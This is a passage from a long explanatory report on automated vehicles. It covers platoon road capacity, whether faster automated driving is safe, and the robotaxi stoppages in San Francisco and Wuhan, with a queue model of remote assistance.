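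| Braking automatically, using sensors and messages | 5.0 m | 10,721 |

The same formula gives about 11,600 vehicles an hour at 120 km/h with a gap of 6 metres, and 12,000 is probably that figure rounded up. This is a calculated flow, and no road has carried that much traffic.

The calculation makes demanding assumptions. Every vehicle is 4.3 metres long, so there are no lorries, and all vehicles communicate, travel at the same speed and brake at the same agreed rate. A warning reaches every nearby vehicle within 0.081 seconds and the brakes respond 0.1 seconds later, a total delay of 0.181 seconds. The gap is exactly the distance a car covers in that time so, as in the worked example, an emergency stop would leave the cars touching, with no margin for a wet patch or a worn tyre. The calculation also leaves out cars that join the motorway, leave it or change lanes.

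The capacity estimate is very sensitive to the delay. *Safe Driving Capacity of Autonomous Vehicles* (Wang and Wei, 2018) assumes that a communicating car needs 0.4 seconds to begin braking after a message arrives. Putting that figure into Tientrakool's formula cuts the capacity at 100 km/h from 10,721 to about 6,500. Other estimates are lower too. Tientrakool cites one study in which cooperative cruise control doubled capacity and another in which it rose by 20 to 50%, while the PATH researchers expected platoons of up to ten cars to double or triple it. A doubling is easier to defend than a fivefold increase.

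The gain also depends on how many vehicles communicate. In Tientrakool's calculation, capacity improves very slowly until about 30% of them do, and quickly only above about 85%. A communicating car that follows a non-communicating one has to keep the longer gap that its sensors require.

### When the messages stop

Radio messages sometimes fail to arrive, and at these distances a car has very little time to wait for the next one. If a car learned of braking only from a routine message sent every tenth of a second, and its brakes took another tenth to respond, it could travel 6.7 metres at 120 km/h before it began to slow, which is more than the 6-metre gap. A braking car therefore has to send an emergency warning immediately, and the car behind must still have enough room if several messages in a row are lost.

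Giordano and colleagues therefore set the gap according to the network's worst expected performance. When a message is missing, a car assumes that its neighbours are moving as they last reported. The error grows with each further loss, so the designers calculate its maximum size and make the gap larger than that. Their simulated platoons never broke the limit. The gap protects the cars only up to the number of losses the designers planned for, and it does not help against a message that arrives on time but is false.

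Beyond that number, the vehicles have to stop cooperating. In Wang and Wei's scheme, a car that gets no reply from the car ahead relies on its own sensors and interprets their readings as cautiously as possible. If the sensors have also failed, it uses preset worst-case values. In *Safe Automated Driving on Highways* (Le Lann, 2017), the platoon splits where the link failed, and the car behind the break slows until it is far enough from the car ahead to drive safely without messages.

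A platoon that loses all its links needs time to widen its gaps. If ten cars travelling at 100 km/h must go from 5-metre gaps to the 19.9 metres they need when relying on sensors, the last car has to fall back 134 metres relative to the first. This takes nearly 50 seconds if it drives 10 km/h more slowly. During the first part of that time an emergency stop could still cause a collision, because a car relying on its sensors takes 0.245 seconds to respond, by Tientrakool's figures, and covers 6.8 metres in that time, more than the original 5-metre gap.

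A full lane has no room for longer gaps. At 5-metre gaps a kilometre of lane holds about 107 cars, and at 19.9 metres it holds 41. If no car can leave the lane, all of them have to slow until 5-metre gaps are safe again, at about 41 km/h by Tientrakool's formula. The lane would then carry about 4,400 vehicles an hour, nearly 60% fewer than before. If people had to drive, it would carry fewer than 3,000. A city that had planned its roads around the capacity with a working network would have a severe traffic jam whenever the network failed, even if every car responded correctly.

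### Cooperative driving in service in 2026

Very little of this is in use. Mizdrak and colleagues describe real deployments as uncommon and say that most share status or intentions (classes A and B). Volkswagen, for example, has sold cars in Europe since 2019 that warn one another by radio of hazards such as a breakdown ahead. The driver decides how to respond. Road trains, signal-free junctions and roadside path planning remain in trials and simulations, and robotaxis do not depend on them.

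Governments have not required vehicles to carry radio equipment. Le Lann expected the United States to require it in new vehicles from 2020, but the regulator never finalised the rule it had proposed. Without a requirement, the first buyers pay for equipment that can communicate with few other cars. Tientrakool calculated that nearly a third of vehicles would need the equipment before a motorway could carry noticeably more traffic.

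## Could automated vehicles safely go faster than human drivers?

Cars that drive closer together would let a road carry more traffic, but only if many of them can communicate. Driving faster would shorten each trip, and a car with quick reactions might be able to do so without communicating with others.

### Who makes the argument

Much of the writing on faster automated driving comes from researchers who study energy use. Wadud, MacKenzie and Leiby (2016), in *Help or hindrance?*, expected that motorway speeds might rise once safe speeds no longer depended on human attention and reaction times. ORNL, the American government laboratory where Leiby worked, added that if automation lets people travel safely at higher speeds, they will probably want to. Taiebat, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *A Review on Energy, Environmental, and Sustainability Implications*, thought safer vehicles could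 conceivably lead governments to relax speed limits. Some energy modellers have assumed, as an upper bound, that driving at 100 mph (161 km/h) becomes legal and routine.

The argument runs as follows:

1. Drivers need time to notice a hazard and start braking, and speed limits have to allow for that delay.
2. An ADS notices the hazard and brakes sooner.
3. An ADS could therefore stop within the same distance from a higher speed.
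4. So it could travel faster without adding risk.

Energy researchers have studied how much more fuel cars would burn if automation made higher speeds safe, without trying to prove that it would. Wadud and colleagues predicted that American cars would travel at about 127 km/h on motorways. They calculated this speed by balancing the value of the time saved against the cost of the extra fuel, and did not account for safety.

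### How much speed quick reactions allow

A car's stopping distance is d = vt + v²/(2a), where v is its speed, t is the reaction time and a is the braking rate. The first term is the distance the car covers before its brakes act, and the second is the distance it covers while braking. A quicker reaction shortens only the first term. The second depends on the tyres, the brakes and the road, and it grows with the square of the speed.

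Suppose a person is driving at 130 km/h (36.1 metres a second) on a dry motorway, reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s². The car travels 54 metres before the brakes act and another 93 while braking, so it stops in 147 metres. An ADS that reacts in 0.3 seconds could stop in the same distance from about 156 km/h, but at that speed the car has 44% more kinetic energy.

| Road surface | Braking rate | Distance a person needs to stop from 130 km/h | Speed from which the ADS can stop in that distance | Extra kinetic energy |
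|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 7 m/s² | 147 m | 156 km/h | 44% |
| Wet | 4 m/s² | 217 m | 146 km/h | 26% |
| Icy | 1 m/s² | 706 m | 134 km/h | 7% |

The gain is smaller on a slippery road because braking makes up more of the total stopping distance. A computer that reacted instantly could stop within these distances from at most 163 km/h on the dry road and 150 km/h on the wet one.

The result also depends on the reaction times compared. *A Study of the Minimum Safe Distance* (Yimer, Wen and colleagues, 2020) uses 0.8 to 1.5 seconds for a human driver and only 0.02 seconds for an automated car, a figure that assumes the fastest possible sensing and braking. *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023) uses one second for an automated car. The car's software may need 0.4 seconds or less to classify and track somebody who has just come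 into view, but the reaction time also includes the delay before the brakes respond. An alert driver who reacts in 0.8 seconds can stop from 130 km/h in 122 metres. An automated car that needs one second would have to slow to 126 km/h to stop in the same distance.

The designers of an ADS could also use its quick reactions to make the car safer at the same speed. At 130 km/h, an ADS that reacts in 0.3 seconds stops in 104 metres, while a human driver needs 147. If a stationary car comes into view 100 metres ahead on the dry road, the human driver hits it at 93 km/h and the ADS hits it at 27 km/h. An ADS travelling at 156 km/h would also hit it at 93 km/h, so the extra speed would cancel the whole safety benefit of reacting sooner. If the obstacle appeared less than 54 metres ahead, the faster ADS would hit it harder than the human driver would.

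### What the car can detect

The stopping-distance formula assumes that the car detects the obstacle in time. A car that can reliably recognise a stationary vehicle 250 metres away could stop for it on a wet road from about 157 km/h, so large objects on a straight road are not the main difficulty.

Small objects are harder to detect. A piece of debris 15 centimetres high takes up less than 0.06 degrees of a sensor's view at 150 metres. A laser scanner with lines a tenth of a degree apart could miss it, because the lines would be 26 centimetres apart at that distance. A car that could detect such an object only within 100 metres would have to stay below about 127 km/h on a dry road and 98 km/h on a wet one to be sure of stopping in time.

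People also miss debris, and they often drive too fast to stop within the distance they can see. If dipped headlights reveal a dark object 70 metres ahead, a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds can stop in time only at about 81 km/h or less, yet many people drive at 110 km/h or more at night. Lasers and radar work in the dark, which gives an ADS an advantage, but the advantage is greater safety at today's speeds rather than higher speed.

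Bends, hills and other vehicles can hide a hazard completely. Graubohm and colleagues calculated how slowly an automated car would have to pass a parked vehicle to stop in time for a pedestrian who stepped out from behind it. They assumed that the pedestrian walked at 1.6 m/s and that the car took one second to react and braked at 6.5 m/s². To pass a large camper van with a one-metre gap on a street with a 50 km/h limit, the car had to start slowing about 20 metres beforehand and briefly drop below walking pace.

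In a simulation of a narrow street with a 30 km/h limit and three parked camper vans, the car took 29 seconds to drive a stretch that would have taken 17 seconds at the limit. With a slow reaction, black ice and a sprinting pedestrian, the same stretch took 76 seconds.

A quicker reaction helps more at short range. If a child steps out 10 metres ahead, a person who reacts in 1.5 seconds can stop in time at speeds up to about 19 km/h, while an ADS that reacts in 0.3 seconds can do so at up to about 35 km/h. Both speeds are well below the usual urban limit, so an ADS designed to avoid every such collision would have to drive more slowly in towns than people do now. Graubohm and colleagues argue that developers should not decide by themselves how much of this risk to accept.

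### Tyres, other road users and crashes

Manufacturers rate every tyre for a maximum speed. The rating is often well above 156 km/h for car tyres, but only 75 mph (121 km/h) for many American lorry tyres. Automation does not raise these ratings or give worn tyres more grip in standing water, where a car can lose both steering and braking.

On an ordinary motorway, a fast automated car would also share the road with slower traffic. Suppose a lorry travelling at 90 km/h pulls out in front of it. To avoid a collision, a person approaching at 130 km/h needs a gap of about 25 metres, given a 1.5-second reaction and braking at 7 m/s². The ADS approaching at 156 km/h needs about 30 metres, even though it reacts in 0.3 seconds. Although the two cars have equal stopping distances, the faster one needs a larger gap because it has to lose more speed to match the lorry's. The lorry driver also has to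 judge the car's speed in a mirror.

Automated cars could also be hit from behind. Yimer and colleagues simulated a person following an automated car that made an emergency stop, and found that a two-second gap was enough only up to 45 km/h. This is too pessimistic because the automated car in their model stops almost on the spot. With realistic braking, two seconds is usually enough if both cars brake equally hard. But if the car in front brakes at 8 m/s² and the one behind at 6 m/s², a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds at 130 km/h needs a gap of about 81 metres, and two seconds gives only 72. An automated car that brakes very well may therefore be at greater risk of being hit from behind.

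When a crash begins without braking, for example because a tyre bursts or another car swerves into the side, the full 44% of extra energy goes into the crash. European standards for roadside barriers specify test cars travelling at up to 110 km/h, so a government that allowed 156 km/h would have to reconsider the barriers as well as the cars.

### How much time faster driving saves

The 40-kilometre motorway trip would take about 15 minutes at 156 km/h, instead of 18 at 130. According to *De ce viteza mare pe autostradă te ajută mai puțin decât crezi*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, driving 100 kilometres at 150 km/h instead of 130 saves six minutes but burns 20 to 25% more fuel in many cars.

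Air resistance grows with the square of speed. According to Wadud and colleagues, it accounts for about three-quarters of the energy needed to keep a car moving at 90 to 120 km/h, so going from 130 to 156 km/h would take roughly a third more energy per kilometre. They estimated that faster motorway travel would raise the energy use of American cars by 7 to 22% across all driving. That could cancel most or all of the 3 to 25% saving they expected from cars travelling in platoons. Taiebat and colleagues cite a measured increase of 13.9% in energy use per mile when speed rises from 70 to 80 mph (113 to 129 km/h).

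People may not want the extra speed. Wadud and colleagues supported their estimate of 127 km/h with a German study that found an average of 140 km/h on autobahns without a speed limit. Jurnalul reports that a study of nearly two billion vehicle passages on such sections found an average of about 113 km/h, with almost 83% of drivers below 130 km/h. If that is typical, most drivers already choose to drive slower than the law and their cars allow.

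Automation also makes travel time less of a burden, so there is less reason to hurry. Wadud and colleagues valued an hour of a driver's time at $18 and expected that a passenger who could read or work would value it at half that or less. If fuel use per kilometre rises with the square of the speed, halving the value of time lowers the best speed from 127 to about 101 km/h. For lorries, they calculated a best speed of only 84 km/h, even with a driver paid $25 an hour. Removing the driver would lower it further, although a haulier with a tight delivery schedule might still choose to go faster.

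### Which limits shared data could relax

Other vehicles or roadside sensors can report a hazard that a car cannot yet detect. Japan's institute for road and infrastructure research, NILIM, has worked with carmakers and electronics companies on roadside services for automated cars. These would report obstructions, queues at exits and tollgates ahead, and would send a merging car the position and speed of vehicles in the main lane.

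| Limit on speed | What shared data could change |
|---|---|
| Sensor range | Roadside sensors and cars further ahead could extend it |
| Hidden pedestrians | Roadside cameras could reveal some of them, but only where a city installs cameras |
| Tyre grip | Nothing, although a report of ice gives a car time to slow down |
| Slower human drivers | Connected cars could announce a lane change, but other drivers might still pull out without warning |
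| Crash energy | Nothing once a crash happens |
| Air resistance | Close platoons could offset some of the extra energy |

These messages are better suited to slowing a car down than to letting it drive faster. A car that receives a warning can brake earlier, and if no warning comes it still has its own sensors. But a car driving too fast to rely on its own sensors has to treat the absence of a warning as proof that the road is clear. For that to be safe, the roadside system would have to watch every metre of road, detect every dangerous object and tell the car when the system was not working. A service that reports most hazards would improve safety at today's speeds but would not justify higher ones.

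### How fast automated vehicles may go in 2026

Germany allows level 3 cars to drive at up to 130 km/h, according to Sports247's *Mercedes-Benz is approved for 95 km/h Level 3 autonomous driving in Germany*, and the UN rules set the same limit. Human drivers may legally go faster on long stretches of autobahn.

| Vehicle | Who watches the road | Top speed | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
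| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot (level 3), Germany | ADS | 95 km/h | Mercedes-Benz is withdrawing it |
| Changan and Arcfox (level 3), China | ADS | 50 and 80 km/h | Approved for certain roads |
| BYD (level 3), China | ADS | 120 km/h | Permit for testing only |
| Waymo robotaxis on American freeways | ADS | Posted limit, up to 65 mph (105 km/h) in some areas | Waymo suspended the service in November |
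| Mercedes-Benz hands-free system (level 2), Germany | Driver | 130 km/h | Launch due at the end of 2026 |

Drive Pilot's operating conditions suggest why the limits are low. Autorevue.cz's *Schváleno* reports that at 95 km/h it worked only in the right-hand lane and behind another vehicle. The vehicle in front has just driven over the same road, so a large obstacle is unlikely to be lying there. Mercedes-Benz hoped to reach 130 km/h by the end of the decade. Its new hands-free system already reaches that speed, but only because the driver must keep watching the road, according to Gazzetta.gr's *H Mercedes-Benz προσφέρει πλέον οδήγηση χωρίς χέρια στο τιμόνι*.

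Waymo's cars could drive up to the posted limit from the start of the freeway service described in InsideEVs' *Waymo Will Finally Let Its Cars Take The Freeway*, so they were driving at ordinary human speeds when they entered construction zones on California freeways. No one was hurt, and the incidents do not show that the cars reacted slowly. The cars failed to recognise or obey a closure, and reacting faster does not help a car that has misunderstood the road. Kelety reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows the state that it has corrected the problem.

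The highest speeds for driverless vehicles may come in Texas, where State Highway 130, a toll road, has a limit of 85 mph (137 km/h), the highest in the United States. SlashGear's *America's Fastest Highway Could Become A Hotbed For Driverless Semis* (2026) reports that the Swedish company Einride hopes to begin testing lorries there around the end of the year, and that Aurora and Waymo also have plans for the road or have begun testing on it. SlashGear expects the lorries to travel at the limit, though the fuel cost and the speed ratings of many lorry tyres give reason to doubt this. Human drivers may already go that fast there. The road's light traffic attracts the companies as well as its speed limit.

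### Separate lanes and racetracks

A dedicated lane for automated vehicles would remove hazards such as lorries pulling out and drivers following too closely. Japan has planned one for self-driving lorries on the Shin-Tomei Expressway. According to the American Society of Civil Engineers' article *Dedicated self-driving truck lane to open in Japan* (2024), roadside sensors would detect fallen objects and help vehicles to merge, and road managers would send the lorries the positions of roadworks in advance. The government presents the lane as a response to a shortage of workers in an ageing country, not as a way to go faster.

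A faster lane would need much the same equipment, with fewer gaps in coverage. It would also need long stretches for joining and leaving. A car leaving the lane at 156 km/h to join traffic at 110 km/h has to slow by 46 km/h before it merges, and if it slows down in the fast lane, it holds up the cars behind it.

Racing shows how well computers can control a car when the surroundings are simple. In October 2021 a driverless car from the Technical University of Munich averaged about 219 km/h over its two fastest laps of the Indianapolis oval. In April 2022 one from the Politecnico di Milano reached 309 km/h on a former space-shuttle runway in Florida. Neither car carried passengers or shared the road with ordinary traffic.

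Automated cars have had more trouble racing one another. At a four-car race in Abu Dhabi in April 2024, the leading car spun, and cars behind it stopped because a yellow flag forbade overtaking. A human driver would have understood that the race had to continue. Racing is good evidence that software can steer and brake at speeds well above any motorway limit, but it provides little evidence about whether a car can recognise a mattress in the road or interpret a road crew's signals.

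### What railways did about speed

Trains became too fast for drivers to rely on sight alone long before cars did. A train's steel wheels have much less grip than tyres, so a braking rate of 1 m/s² is strong for a train. At that rate, a train needs about 990 metres to stop from 160 km/h and about 1,540 metres from 200 km/h. In Germany, the signal warning of a stop usually stands 1,000 metres before the stopping point. Above 160 km/h, a driver who waited for that signal would see it too late to stop in time.

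Railways solved this by sending the information into the cab. Germany requires continuous train control above 160 km/h, and Britain requires signals in the cab above 125 mph (201 km/h). After a collision at Naperville, Illinois, killed 45 people in 1946, American regulators ordered railways to install cab signals or automatic braking wherever trains travelled at 80 mph (129 km/h) or more. Japan's first high-speed line, which opened in 1964, displayed the permitted speed in the cab and slowed the train automatically if the driver exceeded it.

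High-speed rail is the best precedent for the argument that higher speed can justify taking a decision away from a person. A high-speed train's driver can't see far enough to choose when to brake, so the railway relies on equipment that detects how much track is free. But the driver usually stays on board. On the Beijing-Zhangjiakou line, which opened in 2019, trains drive themselves at up to 350 km/h with a driver supervising. The driver can't prevent every collision at that speed, but can still deal with a fault, a fire or a stopped train.

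Some metros have gone further and removed the driver. Kobe opened a driverless line in 1981 and Lille in 1983, and many cities have followed. Most metro trains travel at no more than about 90 km/h. Driverless lines are safe because walls, fences and often platform doors keep people off the track, and a control system monitors the position of every train. The system lets a train move forward only when the section ahead is free of other trains, and a train that loses contact with it stops.

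Railways show that a machine with better information than a driver can safely allow speeds that the driver could not manage alone, but not that the machine would be safe among vehicles it does not control. Motorways are the closest roads to railways because they have no pedestrians or crossings, but anyone with a driving licence can join one and any lorry can drop its load there. A railway also controls which trains enter the track, whereas an automated car must expect vehicles outside its system's control at every junction.

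An automated-only road with fences, controlled entrances and sensors along its full length would be much more like a railway. Its builders could reasonably ask for a higher speed limit, but they would have to show that the sensors detect fallen objects as reliably as a railway detects trains. They would also have to pay for all of this, and the higher speed would save each traveller only a few minutes.

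## What happens when the network or the remote staff fail?

A driverless metro train that loses contact with its control system stops, which is safe because the same system keeps every other train away. A robotaxi that cannot continue also stops, but the buses and ambulances behind it keep coming. A tow truck can deal with one stranded car, but in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026, a hundred or more got stuck in a single evening.

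These robotaxis did not rely on cooperative driving, so the two evenings are poor evidence about platoons or junctions without signals. The cars normally needed outside help only occasionally, but on both evenings many needed it at once.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A substation fire on a Saturday afternoon cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers in the city (Fortune, 2025). Traffic lights went out along major streets, and police officers directed traffic at some junctions.

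Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At some of them, the software first sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks when it was operating on a smaller scale, and staff had kept up with them in smaller blackouts.

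During the blackout on 20 December, Waymo's remote staff at first kept up with requests from its cars. As the blackout lasted into the evening, more cars reached traffic lights that were out, and requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, a Waymo product director told a city hearing, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Each car stayed where it was until it got an answer, in some cases in the middle of a junction.

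The Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, held that hearing on 2 March 2026, and it produced the best public record of the evening. Waymo's data, which the company had at first withheld as a trade secret, showed 1,593 stoppages in the blackout area, each lasting at least two minutes according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The county's transport authority, SFCTA, gives roughly the same figure as a number of cars, but it is almost certainly a number of stops, because Waymo said that just over 800 of its cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m. Those cars therefore averaged about two long stops each, or one for every four or five dark signals crossed, although some may have been stuck in the same jams as human drivers.

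City staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie had more success texting Waymo's chief executive. He sent five messages in three hours with the locations of stranded cars, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. SFCTA records at least three cars that got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters responding to two fires, including the substation fire.

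Somebody had to go out and move more than 60 of the cars. Waymo's roadside crews and tow trucks did nearly all of this, and emergency workers moved two cars, the company told KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). Firefighters can phone Waymo and ask a remote operator to move a car. The fire department's deputy chief said that they could not always get through, and that the operator sometimes could not move it. (Since July 2026 state law has required companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds.)

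Waymo eventually suspended the service, had its cars park and brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed service a day later. Its managers told the hearing that they had wanted passengers to finish their trips, and that they decided to suspend once the electricity company's repair estimates proved too optimistic.

The company has since updated the software in all its cars to take account of regional power cuts, so that they hesitate less at junctions where the traffic lights are out. It says it has also trained its hotline staff better, begun ranking problems by urgency and improved its staffing for large incidents. The managers would not say how long the stranded cars had blocked traffic, how many people they had added or when they would have enough.

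### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Police in Wuhan began receiving reports at about 9 p.m. that Baidu's robotaxis had stopped in the road. More than 100 of the several hundred Apollo Go cars in the city stopped, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. Some were in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out and called the police. Wang's (2026) *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* describes one passenger who spent nearly two hours on the Third Ring Road.

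Help from the company was slow to arrive. One passenger's screen displayed a message promising staff within five minutes. After ten minutes the passenger pressed the emergency button, and an agent blamed a network fault and said somebody was on the way. Another passenger, whose emergency calls kept cutting off, had to phone more than 20 times to reach customer service, according to *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

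Police reported no injuries and gave the cause as a "system failure", without details. A later article on the same site, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says that the cars lost their connection to Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a fallback that stopped them where they were. It adds that several drivers ran into the back of stopped robotaxis. The article names no source for its explanation of the failure, but that explanation fits what the agent told the passenger.

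No official finding has established the cause. Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish the results of its investigation, but in late July neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that by early September Baidu had still not explained the cause or what it had changed. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the same fault could happen again.

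Baidu closed its Apollo Go service across Wuhan on 1 April. Two weeks later, three ministries ordered local authorities across China to inspect their road tests of automated vehicles. Reuters' *Robotaxi Incident Prompts China to Recheck Smart Car Road Tests* (2026) linked the order to the stoppage. China also stopped issuing new permits, so Baidu's competitors could not add cars or enter new cities either, according to The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*. China gradually resumed issuing permits after a safety review ended in late June. Apollo Go began taking passengers again in three Wuhan districts around the beginning of August, mostly on quieter roads away from the centre.

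### Why so many cars stop together

The failures on both evenings were correlated because most of the stops had one shared cause. Human drivers also get stuck, but mostly one at a time and for separate reasons.

Suppose a city has 1,000 cars that drive day and night, and each breaks down once every 1,000 hours. If the breakdowns have separate causes, the city gets about one an hour, and a few tow trucks can cope. If a single fault causes them all, the city gets none for about six weeks and then 1,000 at once. The average is the same in both cases, so a fleet's average breakdown or crash rate cannot show whether a city could cope with many cars failing together.

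One cause can affect many cars even when none of them is faulty. In San Francisco, all the cars were caught in the same blackout, ran the same cautious software and relied on the same remote staff. At the time of the hearing, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines for a fleet of about 3,000 cars across the United States.

A queue for help can stop most of a fleet, as the following example shows. The number of staff comes from Waymo, and the other figures are invented. In a blackout, 1,000 cars each send 10 requests an hour while they are moving. A car that has sent a request stays where it is until somebody answers. The 70 staff each need a minute per request, so together they can answer 4,200 an hour.

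If all the cars were moving, they would send 10,000 requests an hour. The queue therefore grows, but stopped cars send no new requests, so the flow of requests shrinks as the queue gets longer. The system settles when the two rates are equal. If S is the number of stopped cars, then

10 × (1,000 − S) = 4,200, so S = 580.

Once the queue levels off, 580 cars are stopped in the road and 420 are moving. Staff handle 4,200 requests an hour, so a queue of 580 takes just over eight minutes to clear, and each request stops a car for about that long. The number of stopped cars reaches about 470 after ten minutes and 560 after twenty.

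On an ordinary day the same cars might each send two requests an hour. About 32 would be stopped at any moment, each for about a minute, and more than half of the staff would be free. Five times as many requests produce about 18 times as many stopped cars. There is little warning of this on an ordinary day, because the queue begins to build only when each moving car sends more than about 4.5 requests an hour.

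A real evening would probably be worse, because stopped cars cause jams, and jams create situations in which other cars need help. In his commentary *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some of the San Francisco robotaxis were blocking one another. Staff might have to free one car before another could move, which is difficult if the system treats each request separately. Smith also suspects that the industry sorts and assigns requests poorly enough to make delays longer than a staff shortage alone would.

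### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is the usual fallback because a stationary car cannot run into anything. In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) argue that this assumes other road users can adapt to the stopped car. They collected public reports of cases where they could not. In March 2026 a robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped in front of an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting, and emergency workers had to drive it out of the way. During a storm in the same city, several cars pulled over as designed but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. In 2023 about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach.

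These cases show that a car can stop and still be unsafe. They do not show how often stopping goes wrong, because companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently and the researchers had no count of the stops that caused no trouble.

A stopped car is a hazard on a fast road. Suppose traffic on an elevated ring road is moving at 80 km/h and a van changes lanes, revealing a stationary robotaxi 50 metres ahead of the driver behind it. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs 69 metres to stop, and would hit the robotaxi at about 58 km/h. The robotaxi's passengers are in danger whether they stay in the car or walk across the lanes.

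A car should not always get out of traffic before it stops. The crash that led to the end of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, is a warning against such a rule. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The Cruise car stopped, then moved off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) beneath it. Its software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, after which pulling over would have been sensible.

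Regulators withdrew Cruise's permit, and the company eventually closed. Part of the trouble, Tandon and colleagues note, was that Cruise did not at first fully disclose the dragging.

Pulling over would have protected the passengers on the ring road in Wuhan, whereas staying still would have protected the pedestrian in the Cruise crash. To choose correctly, the car has to detect what is around and underneath it and work out what has just happened, and these abilities may have failed. Engineers can make braking to a halt very reliable because it needs little more than brakes and power, but choosing a good place to stop requires most of the driving system to still be working.

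Smith wants the SAE definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard of safety. He argues that a car that stops in a live lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver would not stop, arguably belongs at level 3 rather than level 4. That label would be awkward for the industry, because a robotaxi has nobody on board to take over. Many of the San Francisco cars stopped to wait for permission to cross, which a human driver would not have needed, although at a completely jammed junction there may be no better place for a person or a computer to stop.

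### What engineers can change

The invented fleet gives a rough idea of how much each of the obvious remedies could achieve.

| Change | Cars stopped at any moment | Time stopped per request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 580 | 8.3 minutes |
| 5 requests an hour per moving car instead of 10 | 160 | 2.3 minutes |
| 140 staff instead of 70 | 160 | 1.1 minutes |
| 500 cars on the road instead of 1,000 | 80 | 1.1 minutes |

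Waymo's first remedy was to have its cars send fewer requests to remote staff. This costs little and works on every car at once, but the company introduced the checks as a precaution, so removing them can add risk. The added risk depends on how often staff used to tell a car that its choice was wrong. If they almost never did, the checks mainly created queues. If they did so once in a thousand requests, the hypothetical fleet would make ten bad crossings an hour without the checks.

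Some requests will remain because software cannot yet handle the situation. In a blackout, for instance, police officers direct traffic by hand. Tandon and colleagues cite a system that recognised traffic officers' gestures almost 97% of the time, in about 0.6 seconds, but only under controlled conditions. Three errors in a hundred would be too many at a busy junction, and smoke, rain or an officer half-hidden by a van would make recognition harder.

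A car that makes its driving decisions on board can keep going for a while without outside help. On an ordinary day, each of the 1,000 cars in the invented fleet sends two requests an hour. If the link failed and each car needed five minutes to find a parking place, about 850 would get there without needing help. The other 150 would be stuck, but that is far better than all 1,000 stopping wherever they were when the link failed.

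China appears to be moving towards such a rule. 凤凰网 reports that a mandatory national standard, which reached its final draft in June 2026, would require an automated system to manage by itself when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. The requirement is sound, but tests would have to include the situations that now trigger requests for remote help, because driving without a link is easy on a quiet street.

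The invented fleet would need about 143 staff to avoid a queue in the blackout, but only about 32 would be busy on an ordinary day. A company whose business depends on not paying drivers has a strong incentive to employ closer to 32 than 143. Waymo told the hearing that it forecasts demand and can add remote assistants as required, but it did not add enough on 20 December. Cyprus Mail reports that Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the MIT review of early takeover experiments, told Reuters that the federal government should require companies to have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures.

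Staff can also answer the most urgent requests first, as Waymo now says it does. This does not shorten the average wait, but it can get a car out of an ambulance's way sooner. More staff will not help if the car's software classifies the path they suggest as unsafe and does not follow it. Smith raises the possibility that the cars in San Francisco did not follow any of the staff's proposals, although Waymo's account mentions only the backlog.

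**Spare networks.** Remote assistance needs a working link, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the San Francisco blackout also knocked out mobile phone networks. A car is less likely to lose contact if it can switch between several mobile operators, or to a link that does not use mobile masts. This works only if the links are really separate, because one power cut can disable the masts of several operators. A second network also would not help if the fault lay in the company's own computers, since every network connects to them. If the reports about Baidu's cloud are right, extra radios in the cars might not have helped in Wuhan.

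Taking half of the invented fleet off the road reduces the number of stopped cars from 580 to 80 and barely reduces service, because 420 cars are moving at any moment whether the fleet has 1,000 cars or 500. The other 500 only lengthen the queue. A company that monitors the number of waiting requests could see the problem within minutes and begin withdrawing cars, without waiting for the electricity company to discover that its repairs will take longer.

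Waymo took this approach five days after the blackout, when it paused its San Francisco service because a forecast storm might cause floods and power cuts, according to a CNBC report that Slashdot quotes. Early suspensions will sometimes prove unnecessary, and they leave people without a ride in bad weather. This matters little while most people have other ways to travel, but it would matter more in a city where many had given up their cars, because the service would stop just as they needed to leave. Smith has called for emergency plans that take account of such dependence.

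A car can also check its own perception as it drives. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that runs several AI models side by side and ignores any whose results differ too much from the others. A separate monitor looks for objects unlike anything in the training data. When it finds one, the car switches to a simpler program without AI, which groups the laser scanner's points into shapes and classifies them by size, with boxes for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. If the car still cannot cope, a person in a control centre can change its settings, stop it, drive it remotely or send somebody to the scene.

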